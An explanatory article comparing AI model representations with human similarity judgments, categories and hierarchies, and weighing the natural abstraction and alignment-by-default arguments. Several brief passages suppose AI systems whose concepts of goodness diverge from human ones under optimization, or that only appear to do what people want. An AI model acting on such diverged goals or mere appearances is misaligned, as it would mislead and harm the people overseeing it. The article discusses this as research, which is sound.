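# Do AI Models Form Human-Like Concepts? Comparing Model Representations with Human Similarity, Categories and Hierarchies

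## Human concepts, model representations and how the two are compared

A concept is a grouping that lets a person or a machine treat different things as the same kind. A robin and a penguin do not look much alike, yet people call both birds and expect both to lay eggs. Vision and language models, the neural networks that process images and text, also learn to treat some things as alike and others as different. Cognitive scientists and machine-learning researchers want to know how closely those groupings match human ones. This matters because people direct AI systems with words such as "pedestrian" or "harm", and a system that groups the world differently might apply such a word correctly in every familiar case but wrongly in an unfamiliar one. The answer also bears on an optimistic argument in AI safety that a capable enough AI will learn human concepts, including human values, without anyone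 specifically teaching them.

The word "alignment" has two meanings in this research. Human alignment is the degree to which a model's representations or judgments match people's. AI alignment is the project of making AI systems pursue what people intend or value. A model could sort animals exactly as people do and still pursue goals that nobody wants, so a high score for human alignment doesn't by itself show whether a model is aligned in the second sense.

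### What psychologists found about human concepts

Much of the psychology of concepts starts from similarity. In the 1960s the American psychologist Roger Shepard developed ways of turning similarity data into a map. Each object becomes a point, and a procedure called multidimensional scaling moves the points until the distances between them fit the measured dissimilarities as well as possible. In a recent example, *Visual homogeneity computations in the brain enable solving property-based visual tasks*, 16 people searched for the odd object in arrays made from 32 photographs. The experimenters treated two objects as similar if people took a long time to find one among copies of the other. They then used the search times for all 496 pairs to draw a two-dimensional map of the objects.

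In *Features of Similarity* (1977), the psychologist Amos Tversky doubted that similarity works like distance and checked people's judgements against the rules that any distance must obey. One rule is symmetry, meaning that the distance from a to b equals the distance from b to a. When Tversky asked 69 Israeli students which of two phrases they preferred, 66 chose "North Korea is similar to Red China" and only 3 chose the reverse. A preference between phrases is fairly weak evidence, so he also had two groups of 77 students rate the similarity of 21 pairs of countries on a 20-point scale, with the order within each pair reversed between the groups. On average, students rated the less prominent country as more similar to the prominent one than the other way round. Another rule, the triangle inequality, implies that if a is close to b and b is close to c, then a can't be very far from c. As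 a counterexample, Tversky noted that Jamaica resembles Cuba because they are neighbours, and Cuba resembled Russia because they were political allies, but Jamaica and Russia have hardly anything in common. He conceded that such examples do not strictly refute the rule.

In place of distance Tversky proposed the contrast model, which treats each object as a set of features:

S(a,b) = θ·f(A∩B) − α·f(A−B) − β·f(B−A)

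A and B are the feature sets of the two objects, f measures how prominent a set of features is, and θ, α and β are weights. Shared features raise similarity, and features unique to one object lower it. To see where the asymmetry comes from, suppose a student knows 4 things about North Korea and 10 about China, including 3 that apply to both. People attend more to the subject of a comparison than to the thing they compare it with, so let α be 0.5, β 0.1 and θ 1. The similarity of North Korea to China is then 3 − 0.5×1 − 0.1×7 = 1.8, and that of China to North Korea is 3 − 0.5×7 − 0.1×1 = −0.6. Only the order of the scores matters, so the minus sign has no special meaning.

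Neural networks also represent objects as points in a space, so Tversky's objection applies to them too. It matters less for questions that have no direction ("how similar are these two to each other?"), because α then equals β in his formula and the asymmetry disappears. Most of the questions that researchers now put to people and models are of this kind. In *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment*, Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues (2026) point out another difficulty, which is that similarity depends on context while a model typically gives each object one fixed point.

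Eleanor Rosch, a psychologist at Berkeley, found in the 1970s that everyday categories are graded. People judge a robin to be a more typical bird than a penguin, for example, whereas the traditional view holds that everything that meets a category's definition belongs to it equally. Rosch and Mervis (1975) explained typicality by shared attributes. The most typical members of a category share the most attributes with its other members and the fewest with members of other categories. People are also unsure where some categories end. In *Natural categories*, McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978) had 30 students decide in two separate sessions whether each of 540 items belonged to a named category. The students agreed that a chair is furniture and that a cucumber isn't, but they disagreed about bookends and often changed their own answers about them between sessions.

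Categories also nest inside one another. A kitchen chair is a chair, and a chair is a piece of furniture. Psychologists call these the subordinate, basic and superordinate levels, and people usually name things at the basic level. In *Basic Objects in Natural Categories*, Rosch, Mervis and colleagues (1976) found that the basic level is the broadest at which members still have a lot in common. They asked 200 students to list the attributes of 90 kinds of object from nine hierarchies, with 20 students for each name, and kept an attribute only if at least six students had listed it. This left 3 attributes for "furniture", an average of 9.0 for names such as "chair" and "lamp", and 10.3 for names such as "kitchen chair". Moving down from furniture to chair adds six attributes, but moving down again adds only about one, and kitchen chairs are hard to tell from other chairs.

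Based on anthropologists' work on plant and animal names, Rosch and colleagues had expected maple, trout and sparrow to be basic categories. But for these students, "tree", "fish" and "bird" behaved like basic categories. "Bird" produced 11 attributes, while more specific names such as "sparrow" produced only 14.7 on average. Rosch and colleagues wondered whether a fish specialist would have answered differently. Tanaka and Taylor (1991) later tested experts inside and outside their field. Within their field, the experts used subordinate names as often as basic ones and categorized just as fast at the subordinate level.

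This evidence gives reasons both for and against expecting machines to form human-like categories. Rosch and colleagues argued that human categories follow the structure of the world, where certain attributes tend to occur together. Creatures with feathers, for example, tend to have wings, while creatures with fur mostly don't. If so, there is some reason to expect a machine that learns from the same world to arrive at similar categories. But the expert and the novice live among the same birds and still prefer to categorize them at different levels, so what a learner already knows and what it needs the categories for must also matter.

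### What a model's representation is

A neural network processes its input in a series of arithmetic steps called layers. A photograph enters a vision model as a grid of pixel values. The first layer turns the grid into a new set of numbers, each later layer works on the output of the one before it, and the last layer produces, for example, a score for each label the model can assign. The list of numbers at any one layer, often hundreds or thousands long, is the model's representation, or embedding, of the photograph at that layer. Language models process words and sentences in the same way.

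A single number in such a list rarely corresponds to anything a person could name, so researchers compare whole lists. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which treats each list as an arrow (a vector) and takes the cosine of the angle between two arrows. To calculate it, researchers multiply the two lists entry by entry, add up the products, and divide by the product of the arrows' lengths. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), this gives (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96, so the two arrows point in nearly the same direction. A score of 1 means the arrows point in the same direction, 0 means they are at right angles, and −1 means they point in opposite directions, whatever their lengths.

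How well a model matches human similarity judgments depends on which layer is compared. Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022), in *Human Alignment of Neural Network Representations*, found that the late layers of vision models match these judgments better than the early ones. For ordinary image classifiers, they tested both the final label scores and the layer just before them, and reported whichever did better. *Cat, Rat, Meow* (2025) examines language models layer by layer. Researchers can also ask a language model for its judgments in words instead of examining its internal representations. Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, did this with 77 models because, they argued, there is no general method for finding which part of a model holds its knowledge of meaning. The two methods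 measure different things, since a model's answers need not reflect the geometry of any one layer.

### Asking people about similarity

Human concepts, unlike model representations, cannot be read off as a list of numbers. Brain recordings are one substitute, but Peterson et al. (2018) note that human similarity judgments contain detail that recordings from inferotemporal cortex, a region involved in recognizing objects, do not capture. Researchers collect these judgments in three main ways.

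The oldest way to measure human similarity judgments is pairwise rating. People see two pictures and rate their similarity, for instance from 0 ("not similar at all") to 10 ("very similar"), and the experimenter averages the ratings for each pair. But people may use the scale differently, so one person's 7 may mean the same as another person's 4. The number of pairs also grows quickly with the number of pictures, reaching 7,140 for 120 pictures.

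In the multi-arrangement task, people drag pictures on a screen so that similar ones lie close together. One arrangement gives a distance for every pair on the screen, which saves a lot of time. But the datasets are still small. Two that researchers often use to test vision models cover 118 and 144 images, with 20 participants per dataset.

In the odd-one-out task, participants see three items and pick the one least like the other two. They don't have to interpret a rating scale, and the third item provides a context for comparing the other two. For example, a suit and a car may go together when the third picture is a flamingo. In a closely related task, one item is the anchor, and participants pick which of the other two is more like it. Each answer carries very little information, so the method needs a great many answers.

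Different similarity tasks can measure different things. In *What does perceived similarity measure?*, Hebart, Styrnal and colleagues (2025) ran eight similarity tasks with 100 online participants per task. For photographs of natural objects, sorting tasks mainly reflected meaning, tasks that timed people's responses mainly reflected appearance, and choice tasks such as odd-one-out reflected both. The differences were smaller for more abstract shapes. A model may therefore do well on odd-one-out data partly because it matches people on colour and shape rather than on what the objects are.

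### Comparing two tables of similarities

Ratings and arrangements both produce a table with one similarity for each pair of items, and a model's cosine similarities form a table of the same shape. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) measures the correlation between two such tables. The two systems do not need to share any dimensions, so RSA can compare a person with a network that represents each image as a thousand numbers. The following invented example uses four photographs, which make six pairs.

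| Pair | People (0–10) | Model A (cosine) | Model B (cosine) |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat–dog | 9 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| car–bus | 8 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| dog–car | 3 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| cat–car | 2 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| dog–bus | 1.5 | 0.15 | 0.60 |
| cat–bus | 1 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

Researchers often use Spearman's correlation, which compares only the order of the pairs, because a 9 on a rating scale and a cosine of 0.7 have no common unit. Model A ranks the pairs as people do except that it swaps the top two, so its correlation is 0.94. Model B rates the dog as most like the car, perhaps because both photographs show a street, and its correlation is 0.31. RSA reduces the comparison to one number, which doesn't show which pairs caused the mismatch.

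### THINGS and the odd-one-out score

Most recent comparisons use THINGS, a database that the psychologist Martin Hebart and colleagues released in 2019. It contains 1,854 object concepts and 26,107 photographs of them. The concepts are roughly at Rosch's basic level (dog, car, spaghetti, foot), and THINGS also groups them under 27 superordinate categories such as animals, food and vehicles, as *Disentangling objects' contextual associations from perceptual and conceptual attributes* describes.

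In 2020 Hebart's group reported 1.46 million odd-one-out judgments from 5,301 online workers, who saw one photograph per concept, without captions. By 2023 the collection had grown to 4.70 million judgments from 12,340 people, and Hebart, Contier and colleagues (2023) released it with brain recordings in *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations*. The judgments still cover less than half of one per cent of the 1.06 billion possible triplets of the 1,854 concepts. The participants also came from a narrow group, workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Muttenthaler, McClure and colleagues (2022) warn in *VICE* that results from its American workers may carry the biases of that population, and add that a chef, for example, might group foods differently.

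To score a vision model on these data, the researcher computes the cosine similarity between the model's representations of each pair of images in a triplet, takes the most similar pair, and counts the remaining image as the model's odd one out. The model's accuracy is the share of triplets for which this image matches the human choice. Random guessing gives an accuracy of 33.3%.

No model can get a perfect score, because people disagree. Nearly everyone given a cat, a dog and a candelabra removes the candelabra, but answers vary widely for a knife, a table and a candelabra. To measure the disagreement, Hebart's group collected 25 answers to each of 1,000 randomly chosen triplets. A model does best by always giving the most popular answer, which is right 80% of the time if 20 of 25 people agree on a triplet. Averaged over all the triplets, this strategy is right 67.22% of the time, give or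 take about one percentage point. Researchers call this figure the noise ceiling.

Accuracies on THINGS are meaningful only relative to chance and the ceiling. A model at 50% has covered about half the distance between them. The ceiling is an estimate and probably slightly too high, because even if people chose entirely at random, the most popular of three answers would get around 43% of 25 votes by luck. Hebart and colleagues obtained ceilings of 67.7% and 68.7% from two newer sets of repeated triplets.

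Some participants also saw the same triplet twice, and they repeated their own choice often enough to put the ceiling for predicting one individual at about 86%. This is an upper limit, because the repeat came after only 16 to 20 other triplets and some people may simply have remembered their answer. Even so, much of the "noise" in the main figure seems to be stable disagreement between people. A model that scores 67% would match the majority view but could still miss many of an individual's choices.

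### From similarities to probabilities

Accuracy treats a close call and an obvious one alike. A finer method predicts how likely each answer is. If S(i,j) stands for the similarity of items i and j, the probability that a person picks i and j as the matching pair, leaving k as the odd one out, is

P(i,j) = exp S(i,j) / [exp S(i,j) + exp S(i,k) + exp S(j,k)]

This is a softmax, a formula that turns any set of numbers into probabilities that add up to one. If the values are 0.8 for cat–dog, 0.2 for cat–candelabra and 0.1 for dog–candelabra, their exponentials are 2.23, 1.22 and 1.11. Dividing each by their sum, 4.55, gives probabilities of 0.49, 0.27 and 0.24.

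That probability is low for a triplet on which almost everybody agrees. The softmax depends on the differences between its inputs, and these are small because cosine similarities never exceed 1. Multiplying all three similarities by ten raises the probability for cat–dog above 0.99. The scale doesn't affect accuracy, since the largest similarity stays the largest, but it strongly affects how well the predicted probabilities match how often people agree.

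### Turning millions of choices into nameable dimensions

Researchers can also use the same formula in reverse, starting from human choices and searching for vectors that would explain them. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (Zheng, Baker and colleagues, 2019) introduced a method for this called SPoSE (sparse positive similarity embedding). Each of the 1,854 objects gets a vector, a list of numbers that are random at first. The similarity of two objects is the dot product of their vectors, which the program computes by multiplying the vectors entry by entry and adding up the products. Unlike the cosine, the dot product is not divided by the vectors' lengths, so similarities can grow large enough for near-certain predictions. The program then repeatedly adjusts the vectors to make the choices people actually made more probable.

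Two constraints make the result readable. No number can be negative, so a value can only express how much of some property an object has. The program is also penalized in proportion to the sum of all the numbers, which pushes most of them towards zero. If two dimensions carry nearly the same information, merging them reduces the penalty with almost no loss of accuracy. Zheng and colleagues started with 90 dimensions and ended with 49, and the typical object had clearly non-zero values on only 14 of those.

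People can name these dimensions. One reflects whether something is an animal, others whether it is made of metal or wood, and another is close to redness. The method resolves part of the disagreement between Shepard and Tversky by combining ideas from both. Objects are points in a space, but only shared properties increase the dot product between two objects, much as in a contrast model that counts common features and ignores distinctive ones.

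The vectors predicted 63.7% of choices on new triplets, against an estimated ceiling of 67.3%. In a harder test, Zheng and colleagues collected every possible triplet of 48 objects and retrained the method without any triplet that contained two of the 48. Its predicted similarities still correlated at 0.90 with the measured ones. The vectors also partly capture typicality in Rosch's sense. Zheng and colleagues averaged the vectors within each category and used an object's closeness to that average to estimate how typical it is. The estimates agreed fairly well with published human ratings for weapons (a correlation of 0.69) and vehicles (0.67), but not for animals (−0.14).

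Some parts of SPoSE are arbitrary, such as the threshold at which a dimension counts as empty. Its successor, VICE (variational interpretable concept embeddings), by Muttenthaler and colleagues, replaces each number with a best estimate and a margin of uncertainty. Unlike SPoSE, it assumes that most values are very near zero and that the rest may spread widely. It keeps a dimension only if there is 95% confidence that more than five objects have a value above zero on it. Trained on the same THINGS data from 20 random starting points, VICE kept an average of 44 dimensions and SPoSE 52, and VICE's dimensions recurred more reliably across runs (87% against 81%). With all the data, the two predict people's choices about equally well (63.8% against 63.7%). With a twentieth of the data, VICE still works, but SPoSE's predictions are little better than chance.

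The number of dimensions therefore depends as much on the method and the amount of data as on the mind. When Hebart and colleagues reran SPoSE on the 4.70 million judgments, they obtained 66 dimensions. Some of the new dimensions came from splitting old ones, such as a mixture of "plant-related" and "green", and accuracy did not improve. The general approach has still held up well. *Core dimensions of human material perception* applies it to photographs of 200 kinds of material and finds 36 dimensions, and *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (2026) uses SPoSE vectors as its human reference for models that handle both images and text. Unlike neural networks, however, SPoSE vectors cover only the objects that people have judged, so they cannot predict anything about a new object or even a new photograph.

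## Arguments that capable learners will share human concepts

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, has developed a much more general version of Rosch's idea that human categories follow the structure of the world. He calls it the natural abstraction hypothesis. An abstraction, in his sense, is a summary that keeps some information about a thing and discards the rest. "Tree" is an abstraction because it leaves out details such as the position of each leaf.

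### The natural abstraction hypothesis

*Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (Wentworth, 2021) splits the hypothesis into three claims. Abstractability means that, for most physical systems, a short summary holds all the information that is relevant far from the system. Convergence means that a wide variety of learners will find and use roughly the same summaries. Human-compatibility means that people use these summaries in everyday thought and language. Some of these claims could be true without the others. For example, the world might allow good summaries while different learners settle on different ones, or machines might agree with each other on summaries that no person uses.

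"Far away" can mean distance in space or in time. For example, a full description of a gas in a sealed, insulated box would list the position and velocity of every molecule, but collisions magnify the slightest uncertainty in that list, and it soon becomes useless for prediction. Collisions cannot change the total energy, the number of molecules or the volume of the box, and these numbers determine the temperature and pressure. They are all someone needs to predict what the gas will do in a minute, or what a thermometer at the far end of the box will show. Any learner with limited memory therefore has a reason to track temperature. Wentworth thinks that trees work in a similar way, because the exact arrangement of molecules inside a tree makes no predictable difference to anything across the field.

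Another argument comes from how quickly people learn words. *Natural Latents: The Concepts* points out that there are 2^(2^8,000,000) ways to sort one-megabyte images into dogs and non-dogs. A learner who gave them all equal weight would need about 2^8,000,000 labelled examples, but people usually need between one and five. They must have noticed dogs as a kind of thing before hearing the word, and they must have noticed the same kind of thing as other people, who had seen different dogs. This is good evidence that people share a small set of candidate concepts, but weaker evidence about machines, because some of those concepts could be built into the human brain.

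### Natural latents

Wentworth later worked with David Lorell on the more precise question of when one learner can be sure of finding its own concept inside another's. In *Natural Latents* (2025), they imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make identical predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. Alice and Bob may explain those predictions with different latent variables, which are quantities that a model doesn't observe directly but uses to account for what it does observe. A latent variable Λ is "natural" if it meets two conditions.

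Mediation requires that, for someone who knows Λ, X₁ provides no further information about X₂:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ)

Redundancy requires that either part alone is enough to work out Λ:

H(Λ | X₁) ≈ 0 and H(Λ | X₂) ≈ 0

H is the remaining uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss. Mediation means that Λ includes everything the two parts share, and redundancy means that it includes nothing else. The temperature of a gas approximately meets both conditions when X₁ and X₂ are well-separated regions of the box. You can work out the temperature from either region, and once you know it, measuring the molecules in one region doesn't help you predict those in the other.

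Suppose, for example, that a valve is equally likely to be open or shut, and that a sensor reports its state correctly 80% of the time, with independent errors. X₁ is one batch of 25 readings and X₂ is another. The valve's state meets the mediation condition exactly, because the batches are independent once the state is known. It also comes very close to meeting the redundancy condition. A majority vote over 25 readings is wrong about one time in 2,700, and one batch leaves on average only 0.0017 bits of uncertainty about the valve. With single readings instead of batches, the figure would be 0.72 bits, and redundancy would fail.

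Bob may not think about valves at all. Perhaps he tracks the water pressure in the pipe, or simply memorizes the first batch of readings. Wentworth and Lorell prove that Alice's variable can nevertheless be worked out from his, to within

H(Λ_Alice | Λ_Bob) ≤ ε_med + 2·ε_red

Here ε_med is how far Bob's variable falls short of mediation, and ε_red is how far Alice's falls short of redundancy. If Bob's variable accounts for everything that links the two batches, it lacks at most 0.0034 bits of information about the valve. All information common to both batches has to pass through Bob's variable, and both batches reveal the state of the valve, so his variable must contain it.

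They also prove the converse, that the guarantee holds only if Alice's variable satisfies the redundancy condition. Bob could use either X₁ or X₂ as his variable, so Alice can be certain of recovering hers from his only if each part alone determines it.

Wentworth and Lorell give the example of a coin of unknown bias, tossed in two batches of 1,000. The side that comes up more often in one batch usually does so in the other. The batches may differ if the coin is nearly fair, which leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty on average and a bound of about 0.12. *Natural Latents: The Concepts* shows that no natural latent exists with only three tosses, because one toss reveals far too little about the coin. Similarly, any one dog may have three legs, so the parts have to be large random groups of dogs, and the natural latent is whatever is true of dogs in general.

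The guarantee depends on strong assumptions. Alice and Bob must make exactly the same predictions about X₁ and X₂, although the proof tolerates small errors in mediation and redundancy. They must also agree on how to divide the world into parts, and Bob's variable must explain nearly everything that links those parts. The theorem does not address neural networks or how they learn, so it cannot show that a network will represent a natural latent. Wentworth and Lorell offer only informal reasons to expect this. A learner with limited capacity should prefer the smallest variable that suffices, and a learner that must cope with missing information should prefer variables it can recover from many different parts.

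### Alignment by default

In *Alignment By Default*, Wentworth (2020) asked what shared concepts might mean for AI safety. He estimated about a 10% chance that ordinary training produces an AI with human values.

Wentworth's argument starts with a model that learns only to predict. If it predicts people well, it must contain their values in some form, because values affect what people do. But those values could be impossible to find, as they would be in a simulation of every molecule in someone's body. To make values the goal of a system, engineers need a simple way to point to them, such as one neuron or one direction in the model's representation. Networks do have a similarly simple representation of trees, which Wentworth attributes to "tree" being a natural abstraction.

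Wentworth then extends the argument from objects to values, the step it most depends on. He reasons that "human" is as natural an abstraction as "tree", and that humans have values in roughly the way that trees have branching patterns. He gives a 70% chance that a broad class of predictive systems will develop a simple representation of human values.

Developers would next train the system on data about what people want. Such data are always an imperfect proxy for values, since a rating records what a rater approved of at the time. But if the system already represents human values, using that representation might be the easiest way to predict the ratings. This requires data that are good enough to pick out values but too noisy for the system to learn how the raters actually behave, and Wentworth concedes that such data may not exist. He gives this step a 10–20% chance if the representation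 exists. Multiplying by the 70% chance that it does gives an overall chance of 7–14%.

He roughly halves the figure for the long run, because the AI would have to help align its successors and nobody could be sure that the AI itself was aligned. He most expects alignment to fail because developers keep whichever systems appear to do what people want.

In the comments, Wentworth said he was fairly confident that the things people care about, such as trees, cars and other people, are natural abstractions. He was much less confident about human values, which vary more between cultures than the concept of a tree does. He complained that almost everyone he had talked to about the post had missed this distinction, and later explained that the 70% was for the things people care about. If so, the multiplication above leaves out the chance that an AI also learns what people want done with those things.

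One reviewer of *Alignment By Default* argued that "human values" could mean two very different things. The first is whatever people mean by the phrase. Any model that learns from text will pick up that concept, whether or not it is natural, but it is full of contradictions and would make a poor goal. The second is the values that an ideal philosopher would reach after long reflection, which the reviewer would not recognize even after seeing ten examples.

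Another reviewer argued more modestly that learning about the world first reduces the number of labelled examples a system needs to learn human values. This seems right, and it explains why pointing works. If a stranger who doesn't share your language points at two power outlets, you take them to mean "power outlets" rather than "places to keep a screwdriver away from". But the reviewer added that the system would always need some examples, and that a mistaken account of how the examples relate to values could still mislead it.

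### What the theorems leave out

The most detailed critique of the mathematics is *Natural Abstractions: Key Claims, Theorems, and Critiques* by Jenner, Lang and Chan (2023). They agree that some abstractions are far more useful than others and think intuition and examples support many of Wentworth's claims, but they argue that the theorems add little further support. No theorem showed that many learners converge on the same abstractions, or that the abstractions are low-dimensional. Wentworth had called the second claim "basically proven" but later agreed that this was too strong.

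No theorem showed that abstractions come as separate items, either. A gear's rotation speed and temperature both meet the redundancy condition, but so does any weighted sum of the two, and there are infinitely many. People track speed and temperature, and Wentworth expects other learners to do the same, but the mathematics treats all the redundant information as one block.

Jenner and colleagues also show that the answer can depend on how one describes a system. Suppose two particles are either both left of some point or both right of it, so each position carries information about the other. If a physicist instead describes the pair by its centre of mass and the distance between the particles, that redundancy disappears. Physicists use both descriptions, and the theory does not determine which is correct.

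Their most serious objection, and I think the one that matters most for comparing people with networks, is that information theory ignores how information is encoded. If someone scrambles a message with a function that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse, the scrambled version still counts as containing everything in the original. So even with a proof that Alice's concept is "in" Bob's variable, it might be practically impossible to recover the concept from the variable.

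The 2025 theorem answers some of this. Earlier results often held only at infinite distance, where even the speed of a gear no longer matters, but Wentworth and Lorell deal with two finite parts and measurable errors. The theorem still takes the division into parts as given, and it concerns information, not how that information is encoded. A natural latent also differs from what a person has in mind. The general properties of dogs include a shared genome of about 1.2 gigabytes, as *Natural Latents: The Concepts* acknowledges. Nobody memorizes that genome, and we don't yet know why it helps people to organize their thinking around a variable whose value they mostly don't know.

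Experiments could make up for missing proofs. In 2021 Wentworth planned to build an "abstraction thermometer", a program that would find the abstractions in any environment and present them in a standard form, so that researchers could check whether people would recognize them. Almost two years later, Jenner and colleagues noted that no major test had been done. They judged the evidence on neural networks to be mixed. Image networks often learn similar features, but networks trained on a mathematical task learned different representations even with the same architecture and the same data in the same order. Wentworth and Lorell cite newer findings that modern networks converge on common representations. EPFL researchers have since questioned what the similarity scores behind such findings mean, according to the university's *Do AI systems learn the same view of the world?* (2026).

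### Do shared concepts require shared goals?

A more radical objection is that learners agree because they are alike, with little influence from the world. A robot with a black-and-white camera will not form the concept "blue". A system with unlimited memory can store every case separately and needs no concepts. Goals matter too. For example, two programs that differ only in their goals could play a game on a 6-by-6 grid of squares that they can turn black or white. One scores points for a black top half and a white bottom half, the other for a white rim and a black centre. If both programs have to be short, the first has a use for the concept "top half" and the second for "rim", but neither has a use for the other's concept. On this view, the hypothesis is true only of learners with similar senses, surroundings, limits and goals, which makes it nearly trivial.

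Defenders reply that the game is too small. If both programs were on the same board, each would have to predict the other, so learning "rim" would help the first. More generally, they argue, a narrow system may use only some of the natural abstractions, but a capable one with varied goals will need nearly all of them, since working without them would take enormous amounts of data or computation. Someone who has never seen snow has no concept of it, but would form one within minutes of arriving somewhere snowy. People have even worked out what honeybees' dances mean, though it took years of study.

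These replies are reasonable, but they change the claim from "capable learners will have the same concepts" to "capable learners can acquire each other's concepts when they need them". The new claim is much harder to refute, because whenever a model lacks a human concept, a defender can say that the model hasn't seen the right data or isn't capable enough yet. It is also less reassuring, since an AI that could learn what people mean by "harm" but has had no reason to do so is not much safer than one that couldn't.

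Greater capability may not keep bringing models closer to people. Chris Olah, who studies the inner workings of neural networks, has suggested that very simple models are easy to understand. Somewhat stronger ones are confusing because they lack the capacity to represent the concepts they need. Near human level, he suggests, models' concepts become recognizable, but beyond it they may become alien again as the models find better ones. Wentworth expects that people could learn even unfamiliar concepts, until machines become large enough to use concepts that do not fit in a human brain. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist about AI, would not be surprised to find a thought about electrons inside an AI. He expects much larger differences in concepts that involve the thinker itself, such as "easy to understand", which depends on whose effort is in question.

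### The convergent abstraction hypothesis

The May 2026 post *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* takes a middle position. It accepts that different learners often arrive at the same concepts, but explains this the way biologists explain convergent evolution. Sharks, dolphins and the extinct ichthyosaurs have very similar bodies despite their different ancestry, because they all needed to swim fast and efficiently. But that body shape also depends on having a backbone. Squid, which have no backbone, hunt in the same water and look very different from sharks.

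On this account, concepts arise where learners face similar data and pressures and have few good solutions to choose from. The most general pressure is to save memory. Describing an apple atom by atom takes about 10²⁵ numbers, while treating it as a single object takes only a handful, such as its position and momentum. Practically any learner should therefore discover objects. Other concepts require learners to have more in common. By this reasoning, visiting aliens should have arithmetic and geometry, and probably also "container" and "obstacle" if they lived at our scale. They should have "chair", "money" and "promise" only if they studied Earth or learned from human data.

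Current models learn from human data. *An Ontology of Representations* argues that they converge on the human-scale world as human instruments and theories record it. Agreement between these models and people can't show that the concepts they share belong to the world itself.

Whether a model shares human concepts also depends partly on its architecture. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* uses image classifiers as its main example. They agree with people on ordinary photographs but not on images with tiny, deliberately chosen changes, unless they are designed to be consistent across several resolutions. The author worries that moral concepts may behave the same way. Some people believe that Claude 3 Opus, a language model from Anthropic, found a general and perhaps natural concept of goodness. If it did, people could hand over decisions to such systems with more confidence. But the model's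 concept could also match the human one only in familiar cases, and then the two could diverge once a powerful system optimizes for it.

Several replies questioned whether the two hypotheses differ. One commenter argued that the pressures that matter, to predict well and to use time and memory efficiently, are nearly universal, and that if learners need to share much more than these, the natural abstraction hypothesis becomes too weak to be interesting. Another commenter, in a reply preserved in a later copy of the post, compared the hypotheses to the convergent evolution of wings and the physics of flight, describing each pair as two aspects of the same phenomenon.

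I think the replies are right about temperature and solid objects, where both hypotheses predict agreement for much the same reasons. They are less convincing about concepts such as "promise" or "good", which depend on how people live. Even the commenter who defended universal pressures guessed that the human concept of "good" is not a natural abstraction.

### What the experiments could show

These writers' positions roughly imply the following predictions for comparisons between models and people, though none of the writers gives a full list.

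| Comparison | Natural abstractions | Convergent abstractions | Concepts depend on the learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary inputs | Agreement on everyday things | Agreement, given human-like data | Agreement only where senses, data and goals are alike |
| Inputs optimized to cause disagreement | Agreement mostly survives | Agreement often breaks, depending on design and training | Agreement breaks easily |
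| Different architectures | Much the same concepts | Shared basics, with differences elsewhere | Large differences |
| Growing capability | Agreement rises or holds | Depends on what further training rewards | No general trend towards people |

Agreement between models and people on ordinary photographs and words does little to distinguish the three positions, because the models learned from pictures people took and sentences people wrote. Comparing architectures is more informative, especially when they are trained on the same data. If very different networks agree with people about equally well, the details of the learner probably matter little.

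Optimized inputs are a harder test of the natural abstraction hypothesis, but a failure on them would not refute the theorem, which assumes that Alice and Bob make the same predictions. An image built to make a network disagree with people breaks that assumption. Such a failure would still be a problem for alignment by default, which relies on an AI's concepts staying close to human ones when the AI pursues them as goals.

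The hardest test to interpret is whether models agree more with human judgments as they become more capable. Under Olah's suggestion, agreement could rise until models reach human level and then fall, so a rise among weaker models would not rule out the suggestion. A fall could mean that stronger models use different concepts from humans, or only that they draw finer distinctions than the people who supplied the judgments.

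## Vision models tested on human similarity judgments

Networks trained to label photographs are not told whether a zebra is more like a horse or a tiger. In *Adapting Deep Network Features to Capture Psychological Representations*, Peterson, Abbott and Griffiths (2016) tested whether the similarities in such networks still match people's judgments. They collected 71,400 ratings of the similarity of 120 animal photographs, ten for each pair, and compared the averages with the similarities in three networks. The best network, VGG, accounted for 43% of the variation in the human ratings (R² = 0.43). HOG and SIFT, two older methods that describe an image by its edges and local patterns, together accounted for less than 1%.

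### Six sets of photographs

A longer study by Peterson, Abbott and Griffiths (2017), *Evaluating (and improving) the correspondence between deep neural networks and human representations*, added cars, fruit, furniture, vegetables and a mixed set, with 120 photographs in each. More than 1,200 people gave 428,400 ratings. The researchers also gave each of VGG's features its own weight, chosen to fit the human ratings. This strengthens some of the network's distinctions and weakens others without retraining it. The table shows R² with and without these weights.

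| Photographs | VGG unchanged | Reweighted, new pairs | Reweighted, new photographs | Reliability of the ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 0.58 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.90 |
| Cars | 0.51 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.83 |
| Mixed | 0.37 | 0.72 | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| Fruit | 0.27 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 0.57 |
| Vegetables | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.35 | 0.62 |
| Furniture | 0.19 | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.65 |

Reliability measures how consistent the human ratings are, so it roughly limits how high a score can go. The unchanged VGG reaches about two-thirds of that limit for animals but less than a third for furniture. The animal score is higher than in 2016, possibly because the researchers now put all the features on a common scale first.

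Despite its good score for animals, VGG missed the major divisions between kinds of animal. When Peterson and colleagues drew maps and tree diagrams from the human ratings, the animals formed distinct clusters in a sensible taxonomy. VGG's similarities still placed zebras next to zebras, but categories built from its features grouped primates with four-legged animals, and small land animals with sea creatures. In Rosch's terms, VGG was better at the level of "zebra" than at the broader levels above it. The problem isn't limited to old networks. *When AI "thinks" like us*, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Cognitive and Brain Sciences, reports that vision models generally miss hierarchies with several levels and have trouble with things that are related in meaning but look different. A training method called AligNet aims to correct this.

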